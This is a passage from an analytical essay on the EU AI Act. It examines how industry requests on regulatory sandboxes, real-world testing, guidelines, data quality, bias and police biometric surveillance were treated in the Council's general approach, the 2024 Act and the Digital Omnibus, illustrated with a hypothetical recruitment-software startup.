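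Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements, so it doesn't have to work out its own interpretation. The first such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

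The Omnibus also raises the two size limits. All SMEs without partner or linked enterprises can now use the simplified approach to quality management, including the fifteen-person startup. How much they save will depend on guidelines the Commission must write. The simplified documentation form and the lower fines now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Parliament and Council justify this by the need for a smooth transition as companies grow, which is close to the objection in the 2022 survey. Companies still lose the simplified approach to quality management when they outgrow SME status, although the Act says a small mid-cap's obligations should be in proportion to its size.

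The high-risk category changed less. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI in a product that serves only convenience or efficiency and whose failure would not endanger anyone. It does not change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. That is fair for the list of uses but too harsh on quality management, where even a modest simplification could save a small company more than all the earlier relief on documentation.

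In its statement *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* of 14 October 2025, a month before the Commission's proposal, the European AI Forum asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months. The final law grants 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for products. The Forum also wanted to abolish registration for systems exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), but lawmakers kept it and only shortened the form. The Forum wrote that preparing a high-risk system for compliance could cost "tens of thousands of euros", well below the six-figure sums that many startups had given in 2022.

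When the Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal, Abbou, now the Forum's president, welcomed the delay and the help for fast-growing companies. The European AI Forum's press release *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) says the proposal includes many of the Forum's requests. The release also mentions long-standing demands of the "AI Federal Association", a literal translation of KI Bundesverband, so it was probably first written in German.

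## What became of the requests on sandboxes, guidelines, data and biometric surveillance?

The European AI Forum wanted startups to run their own sandboxes without a regulator. The Council kept regulators in charge but let companies test high-risk systems on real people outside the sandboxes, which gave startups part of the freedom they wanted. It largely met the complaints about data quality and bias, and offered developers consultation on guidelines. The Forum also wanted to abolish the police exceptions on biometric surveillance, but the Council widened them.

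### Two ideas of a sandbox

Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the sandbox idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The Commission adapted it for AI in Articles 53 to 55 of its proposal, which allowed national authorities to open sandboxes but did not require them to. A company would agree on a plan with the authority, then develop and test its system under the authority's direct supervision for a limited time before selling it. If the tests revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company would have to reduce the risk at once or stop.

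Article 54 let sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that served a substantial public interest in fields such as crime prevention, public health and the environment. Article 55 gave small companies priority access to the sandboxes and lower fees for conformity assessments.

The Forum and the Commission agreed that sandboxes were useful but disagreed about who should run them. *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ivanova, 2021), a Commission presentation, listed strong support in the public consultation and the success of sandboxes in finance, data protection and energy among the reasons for including them.

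In December 2020 the European AI Forum described a virtual environment that would limit the harm an untested algorithm could do, with "soft" regulation to keep the cost of innovation low. By August 2021 it wanted a code of conduct to replace compulsory supervision until a startup found "product-market fit", meaning enough demand for its product to support a business. The startup would have to comply with the Act in full only after that.

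Suppose the startup that ranks job applicants wants to try its software on real applications to a supermarket chain. Under the Commission proposal, its country would need to have a sandbox, and the startup would need the authority to admit it and agree on a plan. If the software turned out to rank older applicants unfairly low, the startup would have to fix it or suspend the test. It could not use Article 54 to train the software on old job applications, because recruitment was not one of the article's public-interest fields. The startup would remain liable for harm to applicants, and the proposal did not protect it from fines.

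Under the Forum's version, the startup could adopt the code of conduct and begin testing the next day. The associations did not say who would write the code, who would check that startups followed it or who would be responsible for harm during testing. Ordinary liability law would presumably still apply, so a rejected applicant could sue the startup or the supermarket chain, though she might never find out that experimental software had ranked her.

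The exit point is a bigger problem, because companies usually find product-market fit by selling. The startup might have fifty paying customers and have ranked thousands of people before it decided it had left the sandbox. But if the sandbox remained purely virtual, the startup would gain very little. Most of a provider's duties under the proposal began when it sold a system or supplied it for use, so the startup could already test its software on invented applications without permission. The Forum's request therefore mattered mainly for tests on real people, which are the tests that most need supervision.

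### Supervision or cheap experiments?

Supervisors can stop a harmful test and also learn from it. The European Parliament's June 2022 briefing *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* argues that sandboxes help regulators understand new technology, but warns that companies could misuse them without a suitable legal framework.

Companies may benefit from supervision too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that companies which completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The sandbox also cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. These figures probably overstate how much AI sandboxes would help companies. The British regulator chose its participants, so investors may have preferred them because they were already stronger companies. Financial firms also need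 a licence before they can trade, whereas most providers of high-risk AI check their own products and don't have to wait for authorisation.

The Forum's best argument was the burden on small companies. A company of fifteen people has to spend time on an application, a plan and meetings with officials, and it may not win a place. Marcelin cites a World Bank report which found that extra paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. Places are also scarce. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems. Startups that don't get in still need somewhere to test their products. This is a good reason for a simpler route outside the sandbox, but it does not justify keeping the authorities out altogether.

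### Testing outside the sandbox

Under Article 53 of the governments' general approach, sandboxes remained voluntary for countries and under the authorities' "direct supervision, guidance and support", but they could now include testing in real-world conditions. Participants would remain liable for any damage, but those who kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith would face no administrative fines. Participants could also ask for written proof of what they had done, which assessors could take into account later.

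Articles 54a and 54b created the other route, for the high-risk uses in Annex III. A provider could test its system on real people outside a sandbox, alone or with a future customer, if it met these conditions:

- It sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to object.
- It registers the test in an EU database. For most systems used in policing, migration and critical infrastructure, it can skip this step.
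- It has an establishment or a legal representative in the EU, and sends test data abroad only under equivalent safeguards.
- It ends the test as soon as it has achieved its aims, and within 12 months at most.
- It protects people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- It informs any customer taking part and signs an agreement that divides responsibilities between them.
- It obtains informed consent from the people it tests the system on, who may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests can do without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the person.
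- It has qualified people oversee the test, and makes sure that someone can reverse or disregard the system's output.

The Council of the EU called this testing "unsupervised", which exaggerates how much freedom providers had. They had to report serious incidents, and the authority could change, suspend or end the test.

This is still the closest the governments came to the Forum's idea. A startup would not have to compete for a place, and it could begin its test if the authority did nothing for 30 days. But the conditions would be legally binding, and the startup would have to stop after a year even if it had not found a market.

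Consent would cause the most trouble for the ranking software, because it compares applicants with one another. If forty out of a hundred applicants refused, the supermarket chain's recruiters would have to assess those forty separately and then combine the two groups. A low ranking is also hard to reverse once someone else has the job. In the safest test, recruiters would decide without the software and compare its ranking with their choices afterwards. That would help the startup find errors but reveal less about whether customers would pay for the product.

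The 2024 Act kept this second route in Article 60 but made it somewhat stricter. The authority must approve each test, which may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out.

### Sandboxes since 2022

The Forum had also asked for active support with data, "heuristic knowledge" (roughly, practical expertise) and computing power. The Council added energy, transport, public administration and cybersecurity to the fields in which sandbox participants could reuse personal data. Recruitment was still not included, so the startup would gain nothing. Authorities could bring in other organisations to help with expertise, but the sandbox articles did not guarantee computing power.

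The final Act goes a little further by directing participants to existing services where relevant. The Future of Life Institute lists over 150 innovation hubs, which offer training and technical advice. It also lists four networks of testing facilities, which have over €220 million in public funding for five years. These networks serve farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities, so they would not be much use to a company that sells recruitment software.

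The Forum asked for a report on sandboxes in each country, with roadmaps for harmonising them, and got part of what it wanted. The Commission had already proposed that authorities report annually to it and to the AI Board, a new body of national representatives. The Council required authorities to publish these reports and the Board to publish a summary of the lessons. It did not ask for roadmaps, but the Commission would set common rules on admission, procedures and conditions for participants.

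Under the general approach, a startup in a country that chose not to open a sandbox would have had no national sandbox to apply to. The 2024 Act instead requires every country to set up at least one sandbox or join another country's, with free access for small companies in most cases. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, as European Parliament Research notes.

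Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor in Dublin, in which only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and sixteen had not announced any. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still counted only one in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier, so the number depends partly on what counts as a sandbox under the Act.

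Given this record, the Forum's distrust of sandboxes run by authorities looks more reasonable than it did in 2021, because a self-run sandbox would not have had to wait for a ministry to hire staff. The delay has harmed startups less than it might have, since the high-risk rules for Annex III uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. But if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, startups there will have only four months to use it before those rules apply.

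Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies attracting companies to sandboxes as a further challenge, along with building capacity and coordinating authorities. Governments have nevertheless kept the supervised model. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), they agreed on 4 December 2026 on common principles for sandboxes in general, under which authorities oversee the tests. The Norwegian website Europalov says the Commission proposed these principles for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so they do not replace the AI Act's rules.

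### Guidelines and equal enforcement

The Forum wanted guidelines for particular industries and applications, and wanted AI developers to help write them. Article 58a of the general approach required the Commission to issue practical guidelines when governments or the AI Board asked for them, or on its own initiative. These could cover the technical requirements, the prohibitions and the exception for minor high-risk uses, with examples. The Commission would have to pay particular attention to small companies and to the sectors most likely to be affected by the Act.

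That met the request for guidance fairly well, though the article set no deadline and did not provide for separate guidelines for each industry. Developers got a smaller role than the Forum had wanted. The AI Board would set up a permanent subgroup of outside organisations, including representatives of startups, to advise it on carrying out the Act. The Board could then advise the Commission on the guidelines, but the Commission would write them. An association like the German AI Association could have joined the subgroup, alongside civil society groups, researchers and representatives of people affected by AI.

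There are good reasons for this arrangement. Guidelines can determine whether a company must spend six figures on compliance, so a developer with a product near the boundary has an interest in where the Commission draws it. Industry experts already help write the harmonised standards, which cover technical questions that officials often cannot answer alone. The final Act replaced the subgroup with an advisory forum, which also advises the Commission directly.

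The Forum had also asked for equal enforcement in every country. The Council strengthened the AI Board so that it could help align national practice, including on sandboxes. It also gave market surveillance authorities a permanent group in which to cooperate. The Commission would set up a central pool of experts to support national authorities.

None of this guaranteed equal treatment. The Board could make recommendations on how to set fines, but it could not overrule an authority that was too lenient. The Act set maximum fines, so one country could punish a breach much more lightly than another. Governments had to give their authorities "adequate" money and staff and report on them to the Commission, but the Act set no minimum.

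The problem the Forum described remains. Marcelin warns that uneven resources could lead companies to choose the least strict sandbox. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by allowing the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. That sandbox covers only the systems that the AI Office itself supervises, according to the amended law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The startup with the ranking software would therefore probably still depend on its national authority.

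### Data and bias

The governments came closer to the Forum's position on data. The Forum was right to call the Commission's rule in Article 10(3) unrealistic, because no company could honestly promise that a large dataset is complete and free of errors. The startup's records of past hires, for example, will contain misspelt job titles, missing grades and people who left for unrecorded reasons.

The Council inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete". A startup would have to clean its records as well as it could, but a few remaining mistakes would not automatically break the law. The insertion did not soften the duty to use representative data, but the 2024 Act later did, by requiring data to be "sufficiently representative".

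The Forum made a slightly different argument, that even representative data can mislead and that bias can develop from any dataset. This is true. If the supermarket chain's managers promoted men more readily for twenty years, software trained on accurate and complete records will learn to prefer men. But that is a reason to check for bias as well as errors, and it does little to show that the rule on errors was too strict.

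The associations also wanted lawmakers to separate harmful social bias from useful technical bias. Every system that learns from data has to favour some patterns over others. Developers may deliberately design software that inspects brake parts to err towards rejecting doubtful ones, because a false alarm does less harm than an accident. The Commission proposal required developers to examine their data for "possible biases" without specifying which ones mattered.

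Article 10(2)(f) of the general approach limited this to biases likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The startup could let its software favour experienced applicants, but it would have to check whether this amounted to age discrimination. The provision is one of the clearest matches between the text and the Forum's requests. The Council drew much the same distinction as the Forum by looking at the effects of a bias, though it did not adopt the Forum's terms.

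The request to open up data silos had much less success. Apart from the limited reuse of personal data in sandboxes, the general approach gave AI developers no new access to data held by public bodies or other companies. The EU dealt with data access in separate laws, including the Data Governance Act, which the Commission had proposed in November 2020. That act sets conditions for reusing protected public-sector data.

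### Biometric surveillance

The Commission's proposed ban on live biometric identification by the police had three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, preventing serious threats, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The Forum wanted no exceptions based on the offence. The EU's two data protection bodies had gone further in June 2021, calling for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places.

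The Council of the EU widened the purposes for which the police could use live identification, although it wrote that its text "clarifies" them. It dropped the Commission's requirement that a threat be imminent, and added threats to health and critical infrastructure. The Commission had limited searches for suspects to the 32 types of offence in EU arrest warrant law, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. The Council added other specific offences with a maximum of at least five years, and let the police use the technology to find people who had yet to serve a sentence.

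Some safeguards remained. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, although in urgent cases the police could start first and seek approval afterwards. The exceptions also applied only in countries that allowed them in national law.

The Forum did get one addition when the Council extended the ban to anyone acting on behalf of the police, so a force could not avoid it by hiring a security company. But the Forum had wanted the ban to cover public authorities in general, and the Council's version still covered only law enforcement.

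Governments also rejected a ban on analysing recordings. Police would need one of the exceptions and an authorisation to match faces at a railway station as passengers walked past. The ban would not apply if they ran the same footage through the same software the next day, although the system would still count as high-risk. They could therefore still identify someone who had walked through the station on the way to a demonstration. Two people would normally have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, but countries could waive this safeguard for the police if they considered it disproportionate.

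In June 2023 the Parliament took a position much nearer to the Forum's, voting to ban live identification in public places without exceptions. It would have allowed the police to analyse recordings only with a judge's approval and in connection with a serious crime. The 2024 Act is a compromise. It keeps the exceptions for live identification but again requires threats to life or physical safety to be imminent, and it limits searches for suspects to listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police who search recordings for a suspect normally need authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start.
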